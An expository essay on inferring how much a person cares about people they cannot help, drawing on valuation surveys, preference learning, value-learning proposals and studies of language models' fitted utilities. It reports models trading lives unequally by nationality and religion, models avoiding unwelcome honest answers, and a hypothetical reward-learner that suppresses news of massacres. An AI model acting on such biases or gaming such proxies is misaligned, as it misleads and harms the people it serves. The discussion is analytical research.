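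A rough comparison with the egg vote supports the same conclusion. Woolley estimated that the median Californian would pay about $17 to get 15 to 20 million other hens out of cages. The median household in the Exxon Valdez study would pay $30 to prevent a spill like one that killed at most 150,000 birds, which is a few hundred times as much per bird. The cases differ in many ways. The oil also killed mammals and fouled beaches, and being killed may be much worse than a year in a cage. Still, people seem to decide how much a good cause deserves with little regard for how many animals it would help. Some may also care about species rather than individuals, in which case 2,000 and 200,000 dead birds are equally harmless so long as millions survive.

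Kahneman and Jack Knetsch thought that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, much like Andreoni's warm glow. Carson answers that people in Andreoni's model get no warm glow from paying taxes anonymously, and that motives matter little to an economist as long as people really would pay. That may be enough for a court, which needs a total, but an AI acting on Ana's behalf needs to know her motive. If all she wants is the satisfaction of having helped some birds, a plan that saves 2,000 suits her as well as one that saves 200,000. If she cares about the birds themselves, the AI should make some effort to find the larger plan.

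### When an answer can change something

People can also say yes to a survey simply because their answer doesn't commit them to anything. In 2007, Richard Carson and Theodore Groves described when a respondent has a reason to tell the truth. She must care about the result, believe that her answer might influence the decision, and believe that she will have to pay if the plan goes ahead. Economists call a survey that meets these conditions consequential.

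Suppose that a plan is worth W to Ana and would cost her a tax of T, and that her answer has a probability q of tipping the decision. Saying yes is worth

q(W − T)

more to her than saying no. If q is above zero, this is positive exactly when W is greater than T, so her best answer is the true one, however small q is. If q is zero, both answers are worth the same and she has no reason to think about W at all.

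The tax matters because Ana can't avoid paying it. If the interviewer asked about a voluntary donation, she could say yes to help get the fund started and then leave others to pay. The interviewer must also offer only one price, because respondents who hear a second may start to guess at what the government intends.

The Deepwater Horizon team designed its survey so that people would believe their answers could affect policy. Each household received a letter on US Department of Commerce letterhead explaining why the study mattered for policy, and the interviewer went over it again at the door. The questionnaire said that the government had not yet decided on the programme and would need new taxes to pay for it.

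A respondent who believes all this is doing something much like voting in a real referendum. Her answer is an indirect action that slightly influences a decision about marshes and dolphins she can't protect by herself. Economists usually class such answers as stated preferences and ballots as revealed ones, but the distinction depends on what she thinks her answer will do. The assistant on Ana's phone could treat a consequential answer as another choice with a small expected effect.

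The survey would then have the same weakness as a vote, since a slight pleasure in siding with a good cause, or in pleasing the interviewer, can outweigh a tiny chance of changing the decision. Answering truthfully is sure to be best for Ana only if she gets no such pleasure from saying yes. If she believes her answer can't affect the decision, that pleasure is her only incentive.

Researchers can test how much real consequences change people's answers by asking the same question with and without them. In *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2019) describe an experiment in which people split $100 between two others, such as a neighbour and a stranger, once with imaginary money and once with real money, over a week. The two sets of answers were highly correlated, so people who favoured strangers with imaginary money tended to do the same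 with real money.

This result supports using hypothetical questions, within limits. A correlation compares people with one another, so it can miss an error they all share. If everybody had given strangers $20 more when the money was imaginary, the correlation could still have been perfect, even though every estimate of their concern would have been too high. The main temptation in a survey about oil spills is to promise money of one's own. The experiment left that temptation out, because the $100 went to other people either way.

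### Splitting money between near and far

Enke and colleagues wanted to measure moral universalism, which is how far people's altruism and trust stay the same as others become more socially distant. In their model, with the notation used here, the weight a person gives to being j is

αⱼ = β[(1 + θ)/2 − θdⱼ]

In this formula, the distance dⱼ runs from 0 for the closest people to 1 for the most distant, β is the person's general level of altruism, and θ is how steeply concern falls with distance. At θ = 0, everyone gets the same weight, β/2. At θ = 1, the closest people get a weight of β and the most distant get nothing.

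The survey covered 14,769 people in the United States, Australia, Germany, France, Sweden, Brazil and South Korea in the summer of 2019. Each respondent divided a hypothetical $100 between two people 16 times. Ten of the choices were between a random person from the respondent's own country and someone there with a closer tie to the respondent, such as a relative, a colleague or a person with the same hobby. One was between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world. The other five were between a random person from anywhere and one who shared, for example, the respondent's language or religion. Respondents were to assume that both people were equally rich and would never learn who had sent the money. In parallel tasks, they divided 100 "trust points".

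None of the $100 goes to the respondent, so the splits give information about θ but not β. Someone who cares equally about everyone will split the money evenly, whether they care intensely or faintly. To infer α from these answers, an observer would need to set the scale using a choice in which the respondent gives something up, as Ana does when she takes a detour for her neighbour, and would still have to choose a curve relating concern to distance.

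Even the ratio between two weights is hard to infer from how someone splits money. Suppose Ana gives $75 to a neighbour and $25 to a stranger. If she divides the money in proportion to her concern, the stranger counts for a third as much as the neighbour. But suppose she reasons like the donors in the earlier example, with welfare that grows with the logarithm of income, and both people earn $20,000. Then $100 barely changes what another dollar is worth to either of them, so if she cared even 1 per cent more about the neighbour, she should give the neighbour everything. On this reading, her split implies that the stranger counts for 20,025/20,075, or about 99.75 per cent, as much as the neighbour. Most people who divide $100 are probably following a rule about fair shares, which makes the first reading more natural, but we can't tell from the splits alone which reading is right.

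The answers predict other opinions. Enke and colleagues asked respondents how much their government should collect from each citizen for eight purposes, including foreign aid, welfare, the military and border control. In the five Western countries, universalists wanted a larger share to go to foreign aid, welfare and the environment, and a smaller share to the military, police and borders. A measure combining universalism with altruism and trust had a correlation of 0.33 with a summary of these views. In Brazil and South Korea, universalism had little connection to these views.

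Universalists' support for a policy depended on its wording in a way that fits the theory. They supported military spending more than others did when it was for peacekeeping and humanitarian missions abroad. Their extra support for welfare mostly disappeared when the money had to stay in the community that raised it. Concern for a wider circle of people would explain this more easily than a general liking for left-wing causes.

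Surveys only record what people say about policy, so Enke and colleagues also studied behaviour. They used donations made from 2000 to 2016 through DonorsChoose, an American website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects, and measured how sharply giving from each congressional district fell as the distance to the school grew. They adjusted for how much each district gave and received overall, so a rich district would not appear universalist just because it gave a lot. Districts where giving fell less with distance voted more heavily for the Democrats in 2016, with a correlation of 0.57. When the researchers replaced miles with a measure of how many Facebook friendships link two districts, the correlation fell to 0.49.

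### What it means when answers and behaviour agree

The donations and the survey support each other only indirectly. In the survey, universalists lean left, and in the donation data, districts that give to distant schools vote left. Enke and colleagues did not compare respondents' splits with their own gifts, and a pattern across districts may not hold for the people in them. All the schools were in the United States, so the gifts don't measure concern for foreigners.

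Suppose a researcher made the comparison for Ana, and her answers predicted what she gave to neighbours, colleagues and a charity abroad. This would show that her answers contain information about whatever guides her giving, and it would rule out that she picks them at random or only to impress. It would not show that she gives out of concern for the recipients, because her answers and her giving would also agree perfectly if she based both on the same rule about decent amounts. Similarly, if a survey about caged hens had produced Woolley's $17, both figures could include the pleasure of saying yes.

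People's answers can also differ from their actions without being inconsistent with them. Ana may tell an interviewer that she would accept a $100 tax to help people abroad, but give them nothing herself. She may be as consistent as the rich citizens who favour the law but keep their own $100.

If what Ana says about people she can help has matched what she does, the observer has some reason to believe her when she says how much the prisoners matter to her. The strength of that reason depends on whether she answers both questions in the same way. If she exaggerated how much she cares about her neighbour, her actions would sooner or later contradict her. But she can't affect the prisoners, so nothing she does would reveal an exaggeration about them, and someone who was honest about her neighbour but exaggerated about the prisoners would have exactly the same record as someone who was honest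 about both.

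## Hypothetical choices and the agent's inner workings

Ana has no power over the prisoners, but an AI could ask her to imagine that she did. It could describe pairs of outcomes, ask which she prefers in each pair, and fit a utility function to her answers, whereas surveys of the public ask what people would pay. The outcomes can include people she will never be able to help.

### Comparing two outcomes

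Fitting utilities to choices between pairs of options is called pairwise preference learning. AI companies use it to train chatbots. People compare two replies to the same request, and a program learns to predict which one they will like better. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, where u(A) is the utility of option A:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

The probability that the agent chooses one outcome over another depends only on how much higher its utility is. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, applied to outcomes instead of actions. The prisoners' weight doesn't cancel here, because the questioner can describe two outcomes that differ in the prisoners' welfare by any amount.

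In an invented example, the assistant asks Ana to choose between a world where she is 3 units better off and one where the prisoners are 10 units better off. The second is worth 10α − 3 more to her than the first. If she picks the second 73 per cent of the time, the difference is 1 and α is 0.4. The assistant can also vary the prisoners' gain until she picks each world equally often. If that happens at 7.5 units, α is 3/7.5, which is again 0.4, and this estimate doesn't depend on how consistently she answers.

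With a hypothetical gain of 10 units, four comparisons near the balance point would reduce the standard error of α to 0.1. Reaching the same precision from Ana's real choices would take about four million letters.

The drawback is that she gives up nothing by answering. If choosing the kinder world gives her pleasure worth 2 units, a gain of 10 units will make α look 0.2 too high. Varying the size of the gain would reveal a fixed pleasure, but not one that grows with the gain, because that would look exactly like concern.

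Pooling the answers of different people causes another error. Suppose half of the assistant's users give the prisoners a weight of 0 and half a weight of 1. Offered 3 units for themselves or 10 for the prisoners, they choose the prisoners 52 per cent of the time on average. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives a weight of about 0.3, which no user has. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that fitting one such model to users with different preferences unavoidably loses them some welfare.

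### The massacre that nobody reports

People cannot inspect whole worlds, so they have to judge them from descriptions. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from different possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Unless the AI already knows that this matters to him, it has no reason to show him pictures of the graves there, and he will probably rank that world as high as a peaceful one. If the pictures do include graves, they will probably come from news broadcasts. He will then give low ranks to worlds where a genocide made the news, and the AI may learn that he prefers genocides to be "under-the-radar".

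Suppose the AI fits Ana's rankings with two features, one for whether a massacre happens and one for whether it gets into the news. She ranks worlds with reported massacres 100 units below peaceful ones and can't tell unreported massacres from peace. The best fit gives a massacre a weight of 0 and news of it a weight of −100. An AI with this reward function gains 100 units either by preventing a massacre that would be reported or by keeping the reporters away, so it will do whichever is easier. Showing her more pictures from the same newspapers would only make the AI more confident in these weights.

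As a remedy, Wentworth considers having the AI describe the actions it could take and ask him to rank them. This would work if he could foresee all the effects of each action. But he doesn't have time to trace them all, his beliefs about them may be wrong, and some actions may not fit his picture of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have made sense to someone who lived before modern science.

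A comparison therefore has to describe what happens under both options to everyone the judge might care about, whether or not anybody there would notice, so that she knows what her choice would change. Nobody can list everything, so whoever writes the question must already have some idea of what she cares about. For example, the assistant can safely leave out the colour of the prisoners' blankets only because it already believes that she doesn't mind.

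### Giving someone a different life

Watching Ana make the decision would avoid some of the problems of describing it. *What is ambitious value learning?* considers an idealised version of this. Ambitious value learning means using human behaviour to learn a utility function that captures what people care about, so that an AI can pursue it better than they could. The essay is only about whether the method could in principle define the right behaviour for an AI, so it assumes unlimited computing power and data. The data include what a person would do in any simulated environment, however complicated, with fake memories of their life so far.

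An experimenter like the one in Amin and Singh's work, but with no practical limits, could then have Ana wake up as a guard with the keys to the camp. The results on identifiability suggest that we would soon learn from her choices how much weight she gives the prisoners.

A commenter on the essay objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values. If Ana remembers twenty years as a guard, she may have stopped noticing the prisoners' hunger or grown fond of them. Her behaviour would reveal how much weight the guard gives the prisoners, and the guard exists only because the experimenter invented her past.

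The essay's author suggested keeping a person's real memories and adding only experiences from the present onward. Ana would still be herself when the simulation began. But some decisions only make sense after a long history, and new experiences can change people too. The author agreed that someone who hears one convincing moral argument may end up with different goals from someone who hears another. The author wrote that if different experiences make a different person, then any plan in which an AI optimizes a learned utility function faces a serious problem.

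The commenter proposed that the AI learn in two stages. It would first learn how a person wants to live while working out their values, perhaps somewhere safe with time to think and people to talk to. It would then learn the full utility function only from lives of that kind. The author replied that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go, and the commenter conceded that they often are. Even so, the proposal would let Ana rule out being turned into a guard.

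If Ana knows the simulated prisoners are not real, she is playing a game, and her choices may be weak evidence of how much she cares about real prisoners. But if the simulation is good enough to convince her for years, the experimenter has to consider whether the simulated prisoners can suffer.

### What language models choose

Researchers can already do something like this with language models, the programs behind chatbots. They can restart a model as often as they like, give it any history, and ask it the same question thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this freedom to look for utility functions in 18 models with openly available parameters and 5 proprietary ones.

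The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each question presented two of these as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The model could answer only A or B. The researchers generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They used an algorithm to pick the most informative pairs instead of testing every pair.

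To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An outcome with a large variance is one that the model ranks inconsistently.

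Larger models made choices that fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. For the largest models, the chance that three random outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

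Mazeika and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers that each layer produces as a model reads a description. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the utility of the outcome described. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the models' answers.

The probe's success is better evidence than the answers alone that the model contains something like a ranking, since the probe works from the description of a single outcome, with no alternative to compare. A probe could also score outcomes that nobody has asked the model about. But the researchers trained the probes on utilities from the forced choices, so any distortion in those answers carries over to the probes. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it decides.

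### The price of a life in another country

The most striking results concern people in different countries. The researchers offered outcomes in which various numbers of people are saved from terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a ln N + b

The researchers then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 10 American lives equalled 1 Japanese life. The model also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. In the model's utilities, about 10 Christian lives equalled 1 atheist life.

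The curve helps to explain why these ratios are so large. Under it, increasing the number of lives from 10 to 100 adds no more utility than increasing it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's answers are therefore far from additive, like those of the people who were asked about oiled birds. If two countries have the same a, the number of lives in country 1 that equals one life in country 2 is

exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

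Suppose b₂ is 0.5 higher than b₁. If a is 1, the ratio is about 1.6. If a is 0.2, meaning the model responds less to the number of people saved, the same gap gives a ratio of about 12. So when a is low, a slight preference between countries can look like contempt for one of them.

A reader who reran the released code thought the models were answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. The options described people being saved but didn't mention what would happen to the people in the other option. In one test, there was a 68 per cent chance that GPT-4o-mini would prefer $30 to saving a life. Asked why, it wrote that the money would benefit it directly, and didn't mention that taking the money meant letting someone die. The reader concluded that it was choosing which piece of news it would rather hear. People recover from illnesses every day, so one more recovery is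 less newsworthy than a gift of $30. When the reader reversed the order of the options, the model almost always chose to save the life.

The reader then reworded the options so that each also said who would die. These were the results for GPT-4o:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that says who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
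| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The rankings stayed the same, but the ratios shrank towards 1. Mazeika replied that the team had meant the model to judge the state of the world that each piece of news implied, and that the reworded options implied different states. He couldn't reproduce the preference for $30, and said sums of money were near the bottom of the fitted rankings anyway. But he agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when a model could reason before answering.

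The reply weakens the alarming interpretation of the results. If the answers reflect everything a piece of news implies, the model wouldn't trade lives at 10 to 1 if it had to choose between them. Testing that would require a question that specifies what would be given up with each choice.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked whether wording mattered by translating the questions into seven languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, and placing the questions after long extracts of computer code. The utilities barely changed. But these checks kept the described outcomes the same, while the reader changed the information in the options about the people who weren't saved. The checks also relied on correlations, which can stay high even when the ratios change a lot.

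The finding that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American may have a similar explanation. In the reader's smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when "you" was described as an AI assistant, so the model may not have assumed that "you" meant an AI.

### Making models act on their choices

Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected stated preferences, since nothing happened after a model answered A or B. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model might choose between sorting 10 words and sorting 20, then have to sort them. The models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

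The study confirmed that more capable models choose more consistently, this time with choices that had consequences. But those choices were about tasks, not distant people, and other work suggests that what a model says about people may not predict what it would do. Wang and colleagues cite two such studies from 2026. Huang and colleagues found that different models claim nearly identical values but often behave in ways that don't match them. Yamin and colleagues compared stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence within models.

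The size of this mismatch depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 described dilemmas. When one large Llama model had to pick a side every time, its abstract and dilemma-based rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted. When models could give those answers to the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made so few firm choices.

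For the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48 per cent to 100 per cent. A forced choice between Japanese and American lives may likewise turn "it depends" into an exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models can already express indifference by picking the same letter in either order of the options, and that averaging over both orders cancels out the preference for a letter. That works for a model that is indifferent, but not for one whose answer would depend on facts the question leaves out.

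Economists disagree about how much consistent choices reveal about an agent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models' choices obeyed the restrictions that a utility function implies, and found broad support for treating the models as agents with stable, measurable preferences. Its structural estimates came from choices between investment portfolios. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends using such tests to diagnose how a trained system behaves, not as evidence that it has the kind of stable utility function welfare economics assumes. That caution seems right for choices about distant lives, because a change of wording moved the exchange rates so much.

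Even the "revealed" choices in Mahajan and colleagues' study were answers to written dilemmas. An experimenter could make a model act on a preference about distant lives by letting it decide which country's hospitals receive a real donation. That would be a much better test, but the model would then be able to affect the patients. A choice about people whom nobody in the experiment can affect has to remain hypothetical.

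### Reading values from a program

An observer could try to work out from how an agent operates what it would do in situations it never meets, instead of asking it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a protocol for this called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI first looks for precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing, such as the person who switched it on. It then rules out precursors that aren't its user, such as a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Finally, it infers the utility function the user had before the AI was switched on and acts on that, so the AI gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

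PreDCA treats a person as a program that the physical world is running. To decide whether the world is running a given program, the AI checks whether the world would be different if the program had produced a different output. A program determines a response to every possible input, including inputs it never receives. Ana's program therefore determines what she would do with the keys to the camp, even if she never holds them.

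To score a candidate utility function U, the AI compares Ana's policy with policies drawn at random:

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as Ana's, judged by U]

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as hers, g is 10. The AI also penalises complicated candidates. K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, and

probability of U ∝ 2^(g(U) − K(U))

Without the penalty, even a table would look like a brilliant agent, since nothing is better at being exactly that table.

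Suppose Ana's program covers 40 yes-or-no decisions. Thirty affect only her and her neighbour. In the other 10, she could free a prisoner without giving anything up, and she always does. Random policies make each decision by coin toss.

| Candidate utility function | K | Policies at least as good as Ana's | g | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts Ana and her neighbour | 20 | 2¹⁰ out of 2⁴⁰ | 30 | 10 |
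| Also counts the prisoners | 24 | 1 out of 2⁴⁰ | 40 | 16 |
| Rewards giving exactly Ana's 40 answers | 45 | 1 out of 2⁴⁰ | 40 | −5 |

The function that counts the prisoners is 2⁶, or 64, times as probable as the one that leaves them out. The formula also assigns a lower probability to −R, the reversed reward function from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Almost any random policy does better than Ana's under −R, so g is close to 0. This doesn't refute their result, because the formula rests on the assumption that people tend to be good at getting what they want.

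The example works only because it includes decisions that Ana will never face. In the real world, the prisoners' term cancels as it does in IRL, so the AI has to compare policies across many possible worlds, including some where Ana has power over the camp. How much those worlds count depends on the AI's prior.

One commenter objected that the method might select a utility function that gives 1 if Ana acts exactly as a copy of her brain would and 0 otherwise. This function is very long, but its length is fixed, while the number of choices it explains can keep growing. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits (an actual brain would take vastly more) and a function describing what she really values takes 100. After n yes-or-no choices, the copying function scores n − 1,000, since only her own policy satisfies it.

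If Ana never makes a mistake, her real values score n − 100, which is always the highest score. But suppose she picks the worse option 1.3 per cent of the time, and all the choices matter equally. About 2^(0.1n) policies then do at least as well as hers, so her real values score only 0.9n − 100. After 9,000 choices, the copying function scores higher. It treats every mistake she makes as something she wanted. It also gives the AI no reason to help the prisoners, because it rewards Ana's behaviour and not what happens to them.

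The objection assumes that all policies are equally likely in the random draw. If short programs came up more often, a policy that takes 1,000 bits to write down would appear about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws, so g for the copying function could not rise much above 1,000 however many choices Ana made. But this would also limit the score of her real values, because "Do whatever is best according to U" is a short program if U is short, and it would do at least as well as she does. To avoid this limit, the draw would have to exclude such programs. They could take longer than the age of the universe to run, and Kosoy's theory does allow for limits on computing resources.

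Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous anyway, and that the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risk. An arbitrary choice would be harmless if the remaining candidate utility functions differed only over which brand of tea Ana prefers, but not if they differed over whether she cares about the prisoners.

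## Estimating concern for unreachable beings from concern for reachable ones

Ana's assistant can't check what she says about the prisoners against anything she does, but it has plenty of evidence of how much she cares about her neighbour, her colleagues and other people she can help. It could use that evidence to estimate her concern for people she can't help. To do so, it needs an accurate estimate of her concern for the people she can help and a rule for extending that estimate to the others.

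### Telling kindness from taste

An act that helps someone is not always a sign of concern. Suppose that Ana volunteers in a kitchen, where she can pass tomatoes to the cook beside her. On Monday the cook is Cara, who gains 10 units of welfare from each tomato, and passing one is worth 3 units more to Ana than not passing it. (The cooks and the numbers are invented.) Ana may enjoy passing things and not care about Cara at all. Or she may find it a nuisance that costs her 1 unit, and give Cara a weight of 0.4. If x is what passing a tomato is worth to Ana apart from its effect on the cook, both explanations satisfy

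x + 10α = 3

On Tuesday the cook is Dev, who gains only 2 units from a tomato, and passing him one is worth −0.2 to Ana, so x + 2α = −0.2. Subtracting this equation from the first gives 8α = 3.2, so α is 0.4 and x is −1, which means Ana dislikes passing tomatoes but does it for Cara's sake.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a general method. In their model, agent i belongs to a group of n agents and tries to maximize

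Rᵢ = rᵢ + [λᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ rₖ

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the sum is over the rewards of the other members of the group, and λᵢ is the agent's altruism level. An agent with λᵢ = 0 is selfish, one with λᵢ = 1 counts the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with λᵢ < 0 wants the others to do badly. The observer initially knows none of the rewards or altruism levels but can watch every member of the group.

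If the observer sees only one group, a mistake about λ can go unnoticed. Suppose the estimate of λᵢ is too high by δ. The observer can make up for this by lowering its estimate of the agent's own reward in each state s by

[δ / (n − 1)] × Σ r̄ₖ(s)

where r̄ₖ(s) is the average reward that agent k gets in that state. The wrong estimates then predict exactly the same behaviour as the right ones. In another group, the other agents want different things and behave differently, so the same correction no longer works.

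In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove that if every agent appears in two groups, and the agent's actions have sufficiently different results in each, the observer can work out every altruism level exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. This takes only one more agent than a single group contains. For example, three cooks can form three pairs, with each cook in two of them. The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how often each agent takes each action, and that every agent is Boltzmann-rational given what the others do.

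### Testing the method on simulated agents

Real records are short, so Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian inference to estimate the rewards and altruism levels. One of their methods calculates how a group with each candidate set of values would behave, then scores the candidate by how probable it makes the record. This is slow because each candidate requires solving a game.

Their preferred method first estimates how each agent behaves in each state. It then scores each candidate by

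prior probability × e^(−cΔ)

where Δ measures how far the behaviour is from a Boltzmann-rational response to the other agents, and c sets how strictly the observer expects the agents to respond that way. This is much faster because it doesn't solve the game. In the benchmark games it took about six minutes, while the slow method took more than an hour and a half.

The benchmark consisted of randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. For each game, the researchers created four agents and drew their altruism levels at random from between −5 and 5. Four agents can form four different groups of three. The observer received 200 records of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split evenly among the four. On a scale where random guessing gives an error of 1, the preferred method's error in the altruism levels was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four.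 The researchers also adapted two existing methods to this reward model. These used only one group and had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

The slow method did surprisingly well with one group, with an error of 0.059. The proof implies that behaviour alone can't determine the altruism levels in this case, so much of this accuracy probably came from the prior. In games with four players, the slow method was less reliable and got worse as the record grew. The earlier version of the paper reports that both methods also performed poorly when the prior on rewards was too narrow or too broad, and that estimates of altruism were more sensitive to such settings than estimates of the agents' own rewards.

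A second test used a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with three slightly spiteful chefs who worked in pairs. One was rewarded for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. An AI learned from 1,000 records and then took one chef's place. It maximized its estimate of that chef's own reward plus a chosen multiple of its estimate of the other chef's reward. When the AI had learned from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. The error was 0.025, versus 0.330 when the AI had learned from only one pair. With one of the existing methods, raising the AI's altruism level did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, presumably because the AI had misjudged what the chef was rewarded for and worked harder toward the wrong goal.

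All these agents were simulated and followed the model's rules, so the tests do not show that the method would work on people. The agents also knew one another's rewards, as close colleagues might but strangers would not.

Two other features of the model matter more for the prisoners. First, each agent has the same altruism level towards everyone. The observer relied heavily on this assumption in Ana's kitchen. If her weights for Cara and Dev could differ, an x of 0 with weights of 0.3 for Cara and −0.1 for Dev would fit both evenings just as well. The observer would then have to watch her with Cara on several evenings, with the value of a tomato to Cara varying between them.

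Second, the model divides λ by the number of other people in the group. An altruism level of 0.4 gives one companion a weight of 0.4, or each of a million companions a weight of four ten-millionths. The million companions' combined weight is still 0.4. Under additive values with a constant weight for each person, it would be 400,000. The tests can't show which rule is right, because group size never changed within a test.

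The model's sum also covers only members of the group, so even with a perfect estimate of λ, the assistant can't estimate concern for the prisoners without adding a rule for people outside the group.

### Fitting a curve to social distance

An obvious rule is that concern falls as people become more distant. The psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin described this decline, known as social discounting, with a hyperbola:

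α = 1/(1 + kN)

N is a person's place on a list that starts with those closest to the agent, and k is how fast concern falls as N increases. Once the assistant has estimated k from Ana's concern for the people she can help, it could calculate the weight she gives anyone further down the list.

But other curves have nearly the same shape near the top of the list. The table uses invented numbers to compare a hyperbola that falls towards zero with one that levels off at 0.05.

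| | 1/(1 + 0.05N) | 0.05 + 0.95/(1 + 0.0714N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st person | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10th person | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 50th person | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 100th person | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000th person | 0.00002 | 0.05 |
| First 100 people, total | 35 | 32 |
| First 1,000,000 people, total | 216 | about 50,000 |

The curves never differ by more than 0.07 up to the hundredth person, and the one that levels off gives those hundred people slightly less total weight. But it gives a million people over 200 times as much total weight as the other curve does. Suppose a contract would raise Ana's welfare by 3 units and lower that of each of the million people by a thousandth of a unit. The contract's value is about +2.8 under the first curve and about −47 under the one that levels off.

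A very careful experiment might distinguish these two curves, since they differ by about 0.06 around the twelfth person. But a third curve could match the first up to the 380th person, where the weight reaches 0.05, and then stay at 0.05. This curve also gives the million people a total of about 50,000, and no evidence about Ana's closest 380 people can distinguish it from the first curve.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of formula. For instance, the survey of moral universalism used a straight line that ends at the most distant people, and anyone whose concern does not fall all the way to zero gives those people a positive weight.

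It is also unclear where people out of reach belong on the list, since social distance and reach are different. If Ana's brother were in the prison camp, he might be third on her list, while her bus driver, whom she could easily help, might be in the thousands. A curve based only on closeness gives her brother a high weight whether or not she can help him. That seems sensible, but it assumes that being unable to help him doesn't affect how much she cares about him.

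### Learning which kinds of people count

The assistant could try to learn why Ana cares about some people more than others, instead of placing everyone on one scale. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes that children learn morality this way. A child sees adults make a few decisions about a few people, and has to work out how to treat people nobody in the family has met.

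In their model, an agent gives weight to six principles, which concern itself, its relatives, members of its own group, people who return its favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. Apart from an overall scale that sets how much others count compared with the agent itself, its weight for being j is

αⱼ = φⱼ + Σ wₚ × fₚ(j)

Here fₚ(j) is 1 if principle p applies to j and 0 otherwise, wₚ is the weight the agent gives that principle, and φⱼ is any special feeling the agent has for j.

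Suppose the assistant estimates that Ana gives a weight of 0.8 to a cousin, 0.3 to a compatriot she doesn't know, and 0.1 to a foreign tourist. (These numbers are invented.) If the only relevant principles are family, nationality and common humanity, their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The assistant can predict a weight of 0.8 for a cousin Ana has just discovered and 0.1 for a foreign prisoner.

The model is hierarchical, so the learner estimates the values of individuals and their groups at the same time. In the model, the weights of a group's members vary around a shared average. After watching several of Ana's friends, the assistant would therefore have a reasonable first guess about her weights.

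Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 agents divided into two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by its relatives and members of its own group. It soon learned how those agents weighted the principles, but remained very uncertain about the values of agents in the other group. A group's average helps only if the learner has seen enough of that group.

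The principle that covers all people and one that covers only the people Ana can affect fit her behaviour equally well, as they do a donor's gifts. The assistant needs the weight of the first principle to estimate her concern for the prisoners, but her choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 0.1, her weight for a foreign prisoner could be anything from 0 to 0.1.

This at least gives the assistant an upper limit, provided that no principle has a negative weight or gives extra weight to people because they are out of reach. But how the assistant divides the 0.1 between the two principles depends entirely on its prior.

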